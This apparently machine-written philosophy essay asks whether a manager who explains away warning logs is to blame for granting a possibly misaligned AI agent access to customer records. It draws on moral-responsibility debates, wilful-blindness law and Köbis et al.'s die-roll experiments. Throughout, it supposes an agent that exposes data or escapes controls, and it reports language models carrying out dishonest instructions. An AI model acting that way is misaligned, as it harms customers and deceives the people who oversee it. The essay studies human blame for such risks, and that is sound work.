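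Most philosophers think people can't choose their beliefs at will, so blame for rationalizing has to rest on something Mara did or failed to do. James Montmarquet thinks instead that people directly control how carefully they form beliefs, and so control the beliefs too, much as someone who whistles carefully controls the whistling. Michael Zimmerman replies that whistling is an action and believing isn't. This dispute doesn't affect Mara's case, because answering a phone and asking a technician to check the logs are ordinary actions.

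### The regress argument

Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, describes a hiker, Ed, who strays onto private land without realising it. Ed is to blame for trespassing if he carelessly missed clear signs, but not if he watched for signs and there were none. This holds even though he could have checked the property records in town beforehand, and would hold even if someone had slipped a map of the boundaries into his backpack without telling him. Whether he is to blame depends on whether he did what we can fairly require of a hiker.

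This sounds like common sense, but Rosen and Michael Zimmerman derive a startling conclusion from it:

1. If someone does wrong out of ignorance, she is to blame only if her ignorance is her own fault.
2. Her ignorance is her own fault only if it came from something she did or failed to do earlier, and she is to blame for that.
3. She is to blame for the earlier lapse only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or if her ignorance of that was also her own fault.
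4. This chain can't go back forever, so if she is to blame at all, it must end in a wrong that she did knowingly.

Doing wrong "knowingly" here means doing it while consciously judging that, all things considered, one shouldn't. Philosophers call this clear-eyed akrasia. Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy think that ignorance rarely results from it, and Rosen thinks we can never be confident that it did. If they are right, much of our ordinary blame is unjustified. Zimmerman (2022) defends this conclusion in a book, and a review reposted by Philosophy News quotes him as calling the view "pretty radical".

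The argument also covers ignorance of right and wrong. Rosen's example is Bonnie, who takes a taxi that has stopped for a parent with two children in the rain. She knows she has no right to it, but she thinks other people's interests don't count for much. Rosen suggests that she is ignorant of how much they count. A virus has changed her outlook, so she isn't to blame for her ignorance or for taking the taxi. By the same reasoning, a committed ally who affirms P, and sincerely thinks his profits matter more than anyone's safety, may be blameless. Rosen called this part of his argument "highly tendentious", and many people would rather reject one of the premises than accept the conclusion.

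### Looking for a knowing wrong in Mara's case

Even Rosen and Zimmerman could blame Mara if she once did something she judged to be wrong at the time. The most likely occasion is one of the auditor's calls. Perhaps she saw his name, thought "I really ought to take this, it could be serious", and let it ring. They could then trace her blame for granting the access back to that moment. But if she thought he was fussing about trivia, they would have to look for an earlier occasion when she acted against her own judgment.

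Rosen warns that people who seem to act against their own judgment may have changed that judgment just before acting. *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (FitzPatrick 2008) gives the example of Eric Poehlman, a scientist who committed fraud at the University of Vermont. Poehlman told a court that altering data had come to seem right to him because the people in his lab depended on grants for their salaries. If that was true, he was following his own judgment, though it was a bad one. Likewise, ignoring the phone may seem sensible to Mara whenever it rings.

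FitzPatrick thinks Rosen exaggerates how hard it is to tell whether someone is akratic, that is, acting against their own better judgment. When he starts his third helping of ice cream in a week, he says, he knows perfectly well that he shouldn't be eating it. Feeling guilty during an act is good evidence of akrasia, he argues, though people can also feel guilty about things they don't think are wrong. Mara's tension would be this kind of evidence only if it were guilt, and she may just be afraid of the agent. It would look more like guilt if she also left her approvals out of her weekly report.

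The argument also assumes that a wrongdoer either knew or was ignorant, and it isn't clear which is true of Mara. Zimmerman would count her as ignorant if she wasn't consciously thinking of P when she approved the request. He argues that nobody can act on a belief, or in spite of it, unless it is conscious. Ishtiyaque Haji replies with the case of Susan, whose friends say that taxes are illegitimate. She doesn't find their arguments very convincing, but she wants to fit in, so she consciously concludes that she needn't pay. She still believes, though not consciously, that not paying is wrong. Haji thinks she acts in spite of this belief and is to blame.

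Mara's habits give Haji some support. If she saves new files to a separate drive without thinking about why, a belief she isn't thinking about seems to guide her. Levy would object that we can fairly expect people to do only what they could work out by explicit reasoning, and that people can't reason that way from beliefs they are unaware of. This defends Mara less well than someone whose belief is hard to bring to mind, if a colleague could make her aware of hers by asking why her files are on another drive.

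### Negligence and failure to inquire

FitzPatrick's main objection is to the third step. He considers Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who sincerely thinks his methods are acceptable and dismisses his critics as socialists. Potter never does anything he thinks is wrong, so on Rosen's view he is blameless. FitzPatrick instead asks what we could reasonably have expected of him. Potter is educated and has heard other opinions, and he would never rely on a single firm with a vested interest for advice about the stock market. He could have applied the same standard to his morals, but arrogance and laziness stopped him. FitzPatrick thinks this makes Potter's ignorance his own fault.

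Levy replies that Potter doesn't see his arrogance as a vice, so he sees no reason to correct it, and we can't reasonably expect him to do what would make no sense to him. This is a serious objection in Potter's case because he would need a new moral outlook. Mara would only need to return a call, and she would probably agree that managers should return auditors' calls. She presumably also knows from the rest of her job that a company shouldn't clear a supplier of theft on the supplier's word alone.

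Other philosophers, including George Sher, don't think blame requires awareness. They think a person can be to blame for what she should and could have noticed, even without any earlier fault. In Sher's example, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A mix-up there takes hours to sort out, and she forgets about the dog, which collapses from the heat. She bears the dog no ill will, and it was reasonable to expect a quick stop, but many people think she is to blame.

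Sher's view could explain why we blame a manager who means to read the logs and forgets. Levy objects that people can't choose to remember, so if Alessandra had remembered, it would have been partly luck. But Mara can be at fault even if Sher's view is false, because she hasn't forgotten the auditor, whose name appears on her phone.

### Mara's concern for other people

Nomy Arpaly thinks that praise and blame depend on how far a person's conduct shows concern for what matters morally. Her main example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes this is stealing. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he responds to Jim's humanity, even though he couldn't say this is what moves him. On her view, a person can also deserve blame for showing too little concern, whether or not she thinks she is doing wrong.

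Most philosophers who share this approach still think that ignorance of the facts can excuse, because someone can hurt others unknowingly without being indifferent to their pain. Elizabeth Harman, who thinks that people are often to blame for wrongs they believe to be permissible, allows in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* that Anne may be blameless if she puts cyanide in Bill's coffee thinking it is sugar. If Mara made an honest mistake about the logs, she may be blameless for the same reason.

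But Mara protects her own files and warns her friend, while doing nothing to protect the company's customers. On Arpaly's approach, this is the most damaging fact about her. It might have an innocent explanation, since moving her files takes an hour and refusing the agent could have much worse consequences for her. We could check by asking whether she would refuse if the next request gave the agent access to her own bank details along with the customers'. If she would, having already approved the same access to everyone else's, she was taking a risk with other people that she wouldn't take with herself.

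FitzPatrick objects that we should blame only people whom we could reasonably have expected to do better, and that a person may lack concern through no fault of her own. Levy similarly argues that such theories confuse being bad with being blameworthy. Neither point helps Mara much unless something prevented her from thinking about the customers.

### Responsibility for self-deception

If Mara set out to deceive herself, she is responsible for her state of mind as she is for anything else she does on purpose. On accounts like Mele's, however, her wishes distorted her view of the evidence without her intending it. Nelkin (2012), in *Responsibility and Self-Deception*, regards explaining responsibility in such cases as a challenge for everyone who thinks self-deception is unintentional, including herself.

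Levy describes self-deception as a kind of mistake and thinks we should stop presuming that people are responsible for it. To resist a bias, a person needs some sign that it is at work, and the bias may hide those signs. Someone with no doubts about a belief has nothing to prompt her to check it.

Mara does seem to have doubts, or she would accept an even-money bet on the audit. Levy could answer that Mara doubts the agent and not her own reasoning, so she still doesn't know that she is biased. The distinction is fair, but she doesn't have to diagnose her bias to correct it. Doubting the agent is reason enough to call the auditor, who doesn't share her wishes. Levy's argument would apply better to someone so fully self-deceived that she left her own files on the system.

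Ian DeWeese-Boyd thinks self-deceivers often know that their desires and emotions could bias them, and can do something about it. This is plausible in offices, where people routinely ask someone else to review work they have a stake in. Mara may never have noticed her own bias about this agent, but she has probably seen other managers defend projects for too long.

Nelkin argues that self-deception is driven by a desire to believe a particular thing. In her example, Otis likes to have an answer to everything, so he picks out statistics that let him say which of two great baseball teams would have won. He is biased, but Nelkin wouldn't call him self-deceived, because he doesn't care which answer he reaches. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks this difference matters for responsibility because people can guard against a wish to believe one particular thing more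 easily than against every desire that might affect their thinking. If Mara notices that she wants to believe it was a glitch, she knows which belief to check.

Levy asks whether the process that produced the belief could respond to reasons, and a simple bias probably couldn't. Nelkin asks whether the person could. Suppose Mara's director had demanded a signed assessment of the logs by noon. If Mara would then have read them carefully and reported that they looked bad, she could have examined her belief properly but didn't. Nelkin's question seems better, since we don't excuse a careless driver just because his habit of glancing at his phone can't respond to reasons.

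Elizabeth Linehan argues that people have a duty to examine the beliefs they act on in proportion to the harm their actions might do to others. Annette Barnes describes a mother who convinces herself that her husband isn't abusing their daughter, because she can't bear to think he is. We may pity her and still blame her, because her daughter depends on her to notice. Someone who deceives himself about his singing voice has no comparable duty to examine his belief.

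### The descriptions in turn

Aaron Zimmerman used our reactions to people as evidence of what they believe. Suppose a man absent-mindedly takes his rubbish to the corner where the bin used to be. It would be silly to call him ignorant, or to give him evidence that the bin has moved. Since we don't treat him as we treat people who have a false belief, Zimmerman concludes that he doesn't have one. It does make sense to argue with Mara about the logs, which suggests that she believes the system is sound.

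Schwitzgebel replies that our reactions to such people are mixed, as we should expect if their beliefs are in between. We can praise Juliet for how well she assesses the research on race and intelligence, but not for having deep egalitarian convictions. Similarly, Mara's colleagues could criticize her for misreading the logs, as they would criticize someone who believed the system was sound. They could also criticize her for giving customers' data to an agent she wouldn't trust with her own files, as they would criticize someone who believed it was unsound. Neither criticism cancels the other, so her in-between belief doesn't halve her blame.

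If Mara believes that the agent is sound but has an alief of danger, she shouldn't be blamed for her dread, which was accurate. Whether her false belief excuses her depends on how she came to hold it. Unlike a visitor to the Skywalk, she can't reasonably dismiss her dread, because the logs supported it.

An alief of trust is more like implicit bias, the automatic tendency to favour some groups of people over others. Some philosophers doubt that people are to blame for biases they didn't choose and can't switch off. Others point out that people can control biases indirectly. Juliet can't make every student look equally bright to her, and Schwitzgebel notes that nobody can stay on guard all the time. But she could have them submit essays without their names. Mara may be unable to stop the agent's friendly messages from charming her. If she has noticed the effect, though, she could ask for requests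 on a plain form or let a colleague decide, and she may be to blame for doing neither.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, Angela Smith holds people responsible even for forgetting a friend's birthday, if forgetting reflects a judgment that the friend doesn't matter much. On her view, people are responsible for an attitude if it makes sense to ask them to justify it. We can ask Mara why she trusts the agent, but if her trust is only an alief, it may not reflect any judgment she could defend.

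Holly Smith's example of Clara suggests a limit. Clara dislikes someone but never says so, because she cares about her reputation. After a hypnotist removes that concern, Clara insults the person's appearance. The insult expresses real dislike, but Smith thinks Clara isn't to blame because so little of her character was behind it. Mara could use this defence if she had approved one request in a warm moment and regretted it an hour later, but it is much weaker if she has had weeks to revoke the access.

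Mara is least protected from blame if she has a hidden belief that the agent is misaligned, whether she avows the opposite or only pretends to believe it, because Peels and Haji would not let her plead ignorance. Michael Zimmerman might still excuse her, but only if she never knowingly did wrong in getting into that state. She is most protected if she made an honest mistake, provided that she took reasonable care. If she falsely believes that the agent is sound but suspects that it isn't, she may be to blame just for taking the risk.

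### Granting access at a credence of 10%

The earlier calculations about access counted mainly Mara's own hours. Suppose that wider access would save her company 12 hours a week, or 600 hours over a 50-week working year, if the agent is sound. If it is misaligned, it will expose the records of 2,000 customers, and each will spend four hours dealing with the consequences, for a total of 8,000 hours. If Mara's credence in P is *c*, the expected balance in hours is 600 × (1 − *c*) − 8,000 × *c*. The table gives this balance for four credences used earlier.

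| Mara's credence in P | Expected hours saved | Expected hours lost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, before any warning | 570 | 400 | +170 |
| 10%, in a meeting | 540 | 800 | −260 |
| 19%, after shading the evidence | 486 | 1,520 | −1,034 |
| 65%, after reading it fairly | 210 | 5,200 | −4,990 |

The balance becomes negative at about 7%. At 10%, Mara thinks the agent is very likely sound, and she can sincerely say so, but she still shouldn't grant the access. These figures also treat an hour saved for the company as equal to an hour lost by a customer, which favours Mara, since the customers never agreed to the risk.

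She could defend herself by saying that every business imposes risks on strangers. Delivery vans sometimes kill people, and nobody thinks her company should stop delivering parcels, but it does have to check the brakes. If the audit, which is a similar check, takes a week, waiting for it loses 12 hours if the agent is sound, or about 11 expected hours at a 10% credence that the agent is misaligned. If the exposure is equally likely in any of the 50 weeks, approving now would lose the customers an expected 16 hours before the audit is finished. Waiting therefore makes sense even on this cautious assumption, and much more sense if a misaligned agent would act at once.

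Awareness of the risk may be enough to make a wrong act blameworthy. Alexander Guerrero defends the principle "Don't Know, Don't Kill": if you know that you don't know whether a creature matters morally, you are to blame for killing it, unless you believe something of great moral importance compels you to. Douglas Husak's wider version covers anyone who believes that what she is doing risks being wrong. Guerrero is mainly concerned with moral uncertainty, whereas Mara is uncertain about a fact, but the reason for caution is similar. If she realises there is a 10% chance of exposing 2,000 people's records, she can be to blame without knowing or believing P.

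Defenders of the regress argument can reply that recklessness is blameworthy only if the person thinks she shouldn't take the risk. If Mara sincerely thought a 10% chance was acceptable, they would say she was ignorant of a moral truth. But in the earlier example, she spent an hour moving her files because a 10% chance of losing forty hours was too much for her. She only had to apply the same standard to her customers, just as Potter only had to apply his financial standards to his morals.

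The recklessness argument doesn't cover everyone who rationalizes. If Mara had talked herself down to a credence of 1%, the balance would be 594 − 80, or 514 hours in favour of granting the access, and her decision would be reasonable given that belief. She could be blamed only for how she reached 1%. A person who deceives herself thoroughly may therefore be less reckless on Friday than one who does it badly, even though she did something worse on Monday.

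### What knowledge would add

With a 10% credence that the agent is misaligned, Mara could defend granting the access if it saved more than about 890 hours, and a manager whose agent was keeping a hospital supplied might reasonably take the chance. But if Mara knew that the agent was misaligned, she couldn't appeal to benefits that it would bring only if it were aligned. She would be choosing the harm, or at least accepting it, rather than only risking it.

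She would also owe other people more. A manager with a 10% suspicion should ask for an audit and leave the agent's access unchanged. A manager who knows should restrict the agent, tell her director and warn the customers, and she has no excuse for telling colleagues that it was a glitch.

Most of this would still be true if Mara were sure of P and right by luck, as Dorfman was about the arsenic. So knowledge adds a great deal to a slight suspicion but very little to a confident true belief. Knowledge alone wouldn't satisfy Rosen either, because Mara could know P and still not think granting the access was wrong.

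## How courts and ordinary people judge those who avoided knowing

Many crimes require that the accused acted knowingly. If courts read that requirement strictly, a courier could avoid conviction by never opening the suitcase. So courts treat some people who suspected a fact and avoided confirming it as if they had known it. Lawyers call this wilful blindness or wilful ignorance. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar idea in 1899, but courts still disagree about whom it covers.

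### The car from Tijuana

Agule's *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant* recounts the best-known American case. Charles Jewell and a friend were drinking in a Tijuana bar when a stranger tried to sell them marijuana. They declined, and he then offered to pay them to drive a car into the United States. The friend was suspicious and refused. Jewell looked the car over, saw nothing alarming and agreed, reasoning that if he hadn't found anything, the police wouldn't either. Customs agents found 110 pounds of marijuana in the car.

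The trial judge in *United States v. Jewell* told the jurors that they could convict Jewell even if he didn't positively know about the drugs in the car, as long as he was ignorant only because he had consciously tried to avoid the truth. Browning (1976) approved this instruction for the majority of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented with three colleagues. He thought the jurors also needed to hear that Jewell must have been aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs, and that they must acquit him if he actually believed it didn't.

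Kennedy took these conditions from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on. Under section 2.02(7), a person counts as knowing a fact if he is "aware of a high probability of its existence ...". The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both conditions. It also requires that the defendant deliberately avoided the truth, so being careless or foolish is not enough.

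The Supreme Court set out its own test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil case about a deep fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied a fryer made by the French company SEB. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him about the copying. The Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must both believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The justices meant this test to require more than recklessness or negligence. Kennedy dissented again, this time alone.

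Simons (2022) points out that the Supreme Court passed over real differences between courts. The Code doesn't require deliberate avoidance. On Simons's reading, neither does *United States v. Heredia* (2007), in which the Ninth Circuit reaffirmed *Jewell*, but the Ninth Circuit's model instruction does require it.

Suppose Mara's state made it a crime to knowingly give a misaligned AI system access to customers' records. A prosecutor would argue that she avoided the truth by not answering the auditor's calls. That may be enough, because one federal court accepted that a person can avoid the truth just by suppressing ordinary curiosity (MacLeod, *Belief States in Criminal Law*). But it wouldn't be enough if she ignored the calls because she finds the auditor tedious. Some courts also require proof that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to escape legal liability. The prosecutor probably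 couldn't prove that about Mara, because her aim was to keep the agent.

The requirement of a high probability may also protect Mara. The Code gives no figure, but on the invented numbers used earlier, a fair reader of the three warnings would put P at 65%, while Mara's shaded reading put it at 19%. The test concerns the probability she was aware of, and 19% isn't high. So if she explained the warnings away well enough, she wouldn't meet the test, however strong the evidence in the logs was. The prosecutor's best reply would be that she refused an even-money bet on the audit, which suggests she thought P was higher than 19%.

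### The exception for someone who "actually believes" otherwise

In a 2003 article that MacLeod quotes, Simons called the Code's provision apparently incoherent if a "high" probability means more than 50%, because nobody can actually believe that a fact doesn't exist while knowing that it probably does. Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, reasoned that a person who puts the chance below 50% believes that the fact doesn't exist. If both claims are right, the Code's exception never changes a verdict, because nobody above 50% can qualify for it and anyone below 50% already lacks the required awareness of a high probability.

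Both claims assume that a person has a single, settled estimate, and Mara may not have one. If she has separate beliefs that the agent is misaligned and that it is sound, she could be aware of a high probability of P and also actually believe that P is false. The exception may therefore matter only for people divided in this way, though nothing suggests its drafters had them in mind.

The table shows how section 2.02(7) applies to each description of Mara, assuming that a jury could find out her state of mind and that she can be aware of something without consciously thinking about it.

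| Mara's state of mind | Aware of a high probability of P? | Actually believes the system is sound? | Counts as knowing P? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-between belief in P | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not, since a jury has to be sure |
| A credence in P that rises at night and falls at work | Perhaps at night | At work | Not for requests she approves at work |
| Belief that the system is sound, with an alief of danger | No | Yes | No |
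| Belief in P, with an alief of trust | Yes | No | Yes |
| Belief in P and a separate belief that the system is sound | Yes | Yes | Not under this section |
| Belief in P, with a sincere avowal of the opposite | Yes | No | Yes |
| Belief in P, with a pretense that the system is sound | Yes | No | Yes |
| False belief that the system is sound, with a suspicion of P | Probably not | Yes | No |
| An honest mistake about what the logs mean | No | Yes | No |

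In-between belief is the hardest case for a court. Jurors are usually unsure about a defendant's mind because they lack evidence, and they give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. But if Schwitzgebel is right, they could learn everything about Mara and still have no clear answer to whether she "actually believes" that the agent is sound. A prosecutor could argue that half believing something isn't actually believing it, so the exception doesn't apply. Her lawyer could answer that someone who only half believes P isn't clearly aware that P is probable either. Her lawyer's argument seems better, because the prosecution has to prove that she knew.

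If Mara has two separate beliefs, the exception may not protect her. Section 2.02(7) only substitutes for proof of ordinary knowledge, and a prosecutor who could show that she was aware of P itself wouldn't need that substitute. If she merely avows that the agent is sound, the exception doesn't cover her, but she would be a persuasive witness because she would sincerely tell the jury that she believed the agent was sound.

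The assumption about awareness matters too. MacLeod finds that jury instructions usually leave "aware" and "believe" undefined. In his example, based on a Colorado case, a ski instructor races down a slope and kills another skier. The instructor surely knew in general that such skiing was dangerous, but he may not have been thinking about it at the time. If jurors take awareness of a risk to mean consciously judging at that moment that it exists, he may not have been aware of it, and Mara wasn't either if her belief in P was hidden.

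The exception also covers unreasonable beliefs, as long as the person actually holds them. So Mara does better under the Code if she deceives herself completely than if she doesn't fully succeed. She might still be guilty of a lesser crime that requires only recklessness, but the sentence can be much shorter. MacLeod notes that in Colorado a knowing homicide carries 16 to 48 years in prison, while a reckless one carries two to six.

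### California's rule about false statements

California's SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is less lenient toward people who deceive themselves. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, who train or begin to train AI models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger companies.

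The ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A sincere but unreasonable statement isn't exempt.

None of this binds Mara, whose company uses an agent but doesn't train frontier models. Her remark about a glitch probably wouldn't concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Suppose instead that she worked for a large developer and wrote its public statement attributing reports of an agent escaping its controls to a glitch. If she had explained away good evidence, the developer could perhaps show good faith, but it would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. The developer's good faith would be harder to judge if an engineer had seen the evidence but never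 spoke to the statement's author.

### Avoiding evidence and explaining it away

Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that a colleague, Karl Hanke, warned him never to accept an invitation to inspect a concentration camp. Speer said he asked nobody what Hanke had seen, because he didn't want to know. It is disputed whether he knew so little, but Lynch, in *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception*, accepts his account for the sake of analysing what wilful ignorance is.

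On Lynch's analysis, a wilfully ignorant person reasonably suspects something true, knows how to find out, and avoids finding out because he doesn't want to know. Finding out must not be too demanding, and it must be at least arguable that he should know. A shopper who wonders whether a toothbrush comes from a nasty corporation but buys it without checking isn't wilfully ignorant, because if he had to check that, he would have to investigate everything he buys. A father who stays away from court to avoid hearing how a killer tortured his daughter isn't wilfully ignorant either, because nobody thinks he ought to know.

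Lynch thinks wilful ignorance is different from self-deception, though many philosophers have treated it as a kind of self-deception. A wilfully ignorant person has a suspicion, supported by his evidence, that he deliberately leaves unconfirmed. If he already believed that nothing was wrong, he would have nothing to avoid finding out. A self-deceived person has usually met stronger evidence and explained it away, so he is more confident in a falsehood than the evidence allows. Becoming fully aware of the self-deception would end it, whereas a person can remain wilfully ignorant while fully aware that he is avoiding the truth. Lynch concludes that wilful ignorance is generally more blameworthy, and compares self-deception to negligence.

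Mara seems to do both. She avoids hearing what the auditor would tell her, and she explains away the logs she has already read. Lynch allows for such mixtures, and describes how Speer might have moved from one condition to the other by telling himself that Hanke was oversensitive or had seen an isolated incident. If Mara ignores a call on Monday because she suspects the agent, but has convinced herself by Friday that it is sound, she is no longer wilfully ignorant when she grants the access, and the Code's exception would cover her then, though it would not have on Monday.

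It would be odd to conclude that Mara became less blameworthy over the week. Lynch's ranking compares someone who avoids evidence with someone who deceives himself, and she did the first and then the second. His comparison with negligence also fits her less well if she began explaining the logs away to make the next call easier to ignore.

### Whether avoiding knowledge is as bad as having it

Courts usually justify the doctrine by saying that people who keep themselves ignorant are as culpable as people who know, and so may be treated as if they had known. Alexander Sarch's *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019) presents this equal culpability thesis as the traditional justification. But Sarch had already argued, in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), that the thesis is too broad if it covers everyone who avoids the truth. Suppose a manager leaves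 an auditor's report unopened because it also contains his colleagues' medical records. If he approves the agent's request despite some suspicion, he does wrong, but he is less culpable than a manager who read the report and approved the request anyway.

Sarch therefore restricts the thesis. In the definition that Webster (2021) quotes, two people commit the same prohibited act and differ only in that one knows the incriminating fact and the other is wilfully ignorant of it. They are equally culpable only if the ignorance is itself culpable enough. Ferzan, in *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant*, explains that Sarch reaches this result by combining the fault of taking the risk with the fault of failing in the duty to inform oneself, which together amount to the culpability of knowing.

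Mara's failure to inform herself was serious, because strangers' records were at stake and she only had to answer the phone. How serious her other fault was, taking the risk, depends on her credence. If it was 65%, the two faults together might make her as culpable as someone who knew. If it was 10%, that is much harder to accept, because she thought the risk would very probably turn out well. Sarch's restriction identifies the right things for a court to consider, but nobody has a way to measure them and add them up.

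Some legal theorists also think that Mara would be less culpable than someone who knew the truth if she would have refused the access after learning it. This seems too lenient as a general rule. She might have ignored the auditor because she knew that his answer could oblige her to refuse. Her willingness to refuse would then explain why she avoided him, and it is strange to count it in her favour.

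Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan think that the typical wilfully blind person is simply reckless. They point out that we wouldn't say someone knew a fact if he took the same risk for good reasons, so disapproving of a person's reasons can't turn his suspicion into knowledge. Husak and Callender object that courts may punish only what the law already forbids, so if a statute covers people who act "knowingly", a judge shouldn't extend it to people who seem equally bad. Kennedy made the same objection in his *Global-Tech* dissent, writing that "Willful blindness is not knowledge". A legislature can meet this objection by enacting a provision like the Code's, but federal judges have mostly developed the doctrine themselves.

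Suppose a courier thinks it 60% likely that a briefcase contains drugs, and it does. MacLeod predicts that if the briefcase is locked and she can't learn more, jurors will say she knew, because she should have acted as if there were drugs inside. If she could easily open it, they are less likely to say she knew, because she should have looked before deciding, though being able to check arguably makes her more culpable. Mara could also have checked easily, since the auditor kept ringing.

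Jurors may not be able to apply such fine distinctions anyway. MacLeod reports an experiment by Francis Shen and colleagues, who gave people eligible for jury service the Code's definitions and asked them to label descriptions of a person's state of mind. Participants labelled knowledge correctly 50% of the time and called it recklessness 30% of the time. They labelled recklessness correctly 40% of the time and called it knowledge 42% of the time. Since wilful ignorance is supposed to lie between the two, we can't be confident that a jury would classify Mara consistently.

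### How people judge a courier who didn't look

Kirfel and Hannikainen (2023), in *Why blame the ostrich?*, ran two experiments based on *Jewell*, in which a man transports a suitcase he deliberately avoids inspecting. They varied whether he suspected anything, whether his suspicion was reasonable and how specific it was. Participants judged that wilful ignorance partly satisfied the law's requirement of a guilty mind, but less fully than knowledge did. This is some evidence that most people don't share the courts' view that the two are equally bad.

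Participants held a man's ignorance against him as long as he suspected that he was involved in a crime, even if the suspicion was unreasonable or false. Lynch would not call a man with an unfounded suspicion wilfully ignorant, so ordinary people seem to be judging something else, perhaps his character. In *A framework for blaming willful ignorance*, Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025) report that participants expected the wilfully ignorant man to steal in a task about dividing money, and an unsuspecting man to share fairly.

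These results suggest that people would blame Mara for her suspicion without deciding whether it amounted to belief. But the researchers varied how the courier's suspicion arose and what it was about, and Mara may no longer be suspicious. A study of how people judge half-knowing helpers would also need a courier who sincerely concludes that the suitcase is clean but keeps his own luggage well away from it.

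Other experiments help explain the blame. Kirfel and others found that participants thought a chief executive who had chosen not to learn about a product's harms would more likely have launched it even knowing the harms than one who was ignorant by accident. When the researchers stated what the executive would have done, it mattered less whether the ignorance was deliberate. *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility* (Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz, 2024) compared people who didn't want to know with people who wanted to but couldn't find out, and people who asked and got a wrong answer. Participants held people less responsible if they had wanted to know. Kirfel and colleagues also report that participants blamed wilful ignorance less when finding out was burdensome. Neither excuse helps Mara much, because answering a phone takes almost no effort.

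Staying ignorant can still reduce punishment. In the laboratory game in *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?*, one player divided money and could choose not to learn what another would receive, and a third player could then punish the first. When the result was unfair, ignorant players received less punishment than those who had looked and made the same choice. When it wasn't unfair, they received more, so people also seem to punish the refusal to look. Researchers who pooled 22 studies with more than 6,000 participants found that 40% chose not to know how their decisions affected others, according to Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*. These participants could typically stay ignorant by not pressing a button, whereas Mara has to deal with logs she has already read.

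### Unconscious bias and automatic bias

In *Do Theories of Implicit Race Bias Change Moral Judgments?* (2010), Daryl Cameron, Keith Payne and Joshua Knobe asked participants to judge a white man who sincerely favours equality but discriminates against Black people. Some participants read that he was unaware of his bias, some read that he was aware of it but found it hard to control, and some read no theory of bias. Those who read that he was unaware held him less responsible than either of the other groups did.

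People who judged Mara in the same way would blame her more for trusting the agent if she had noticed that its friendly messages were charming her and kept approving its requests than if she hadn't noticed.

The result should not be applied to a hidden belief that the agent is misaligned. The man's unconscious bias caused the harm, so being unaware of it gave him an excuse. Mara's hidden belief would be true, and acting on it would have prevented harm. People might well judge her more harshly for having the right answer somewhere in her mind and not using it.

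### People who let an AI cheat for them

The experiments described so far mostly concern how people judge those who avoid knowledge, while Nils Köbis and colleagues studied how people behave when they can leave the details to a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people saw a die roll and reported the number, earning more money for higher reports. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

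Other participants told a machine how to report for them. When they had to write explicit rules, such as "when you see a two, report a two", about 75% remained honest. When they instead chose a goal for the machine on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, only 12% to 16% did. Choosing a goal let people bring about cheating without ordering it. In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and large language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human helpers did. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

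The operator of the MJ Rathbun agent similarly let it decide how to answer comments. Mara could also leave the details to her agent, by telling it to get the parcels out on time and never mentioning credentials. Given the experiments, she would plausibly find this easier to live with than ordering it to use other people's passwords.

But a participant who turned the scale toward profit may have known what would happen. Köbis and colleagues measured what participants asked for, which doesn't show whether they hid the meaning of the request from themselves. Their machines cheated because users had asked for profit, so the machines weren't misaligned in the way Mara's agent is. The participants also hadn't received any warnings to explain away. In a closer test, the machine would misreport a few rolls against its user's instructions, and the researchers would show the user the record and then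 offer to let the machine handle larger sums. They could ask each user whether the misreports were a glitch, and offer a private bet on whether the machine would misreport again.
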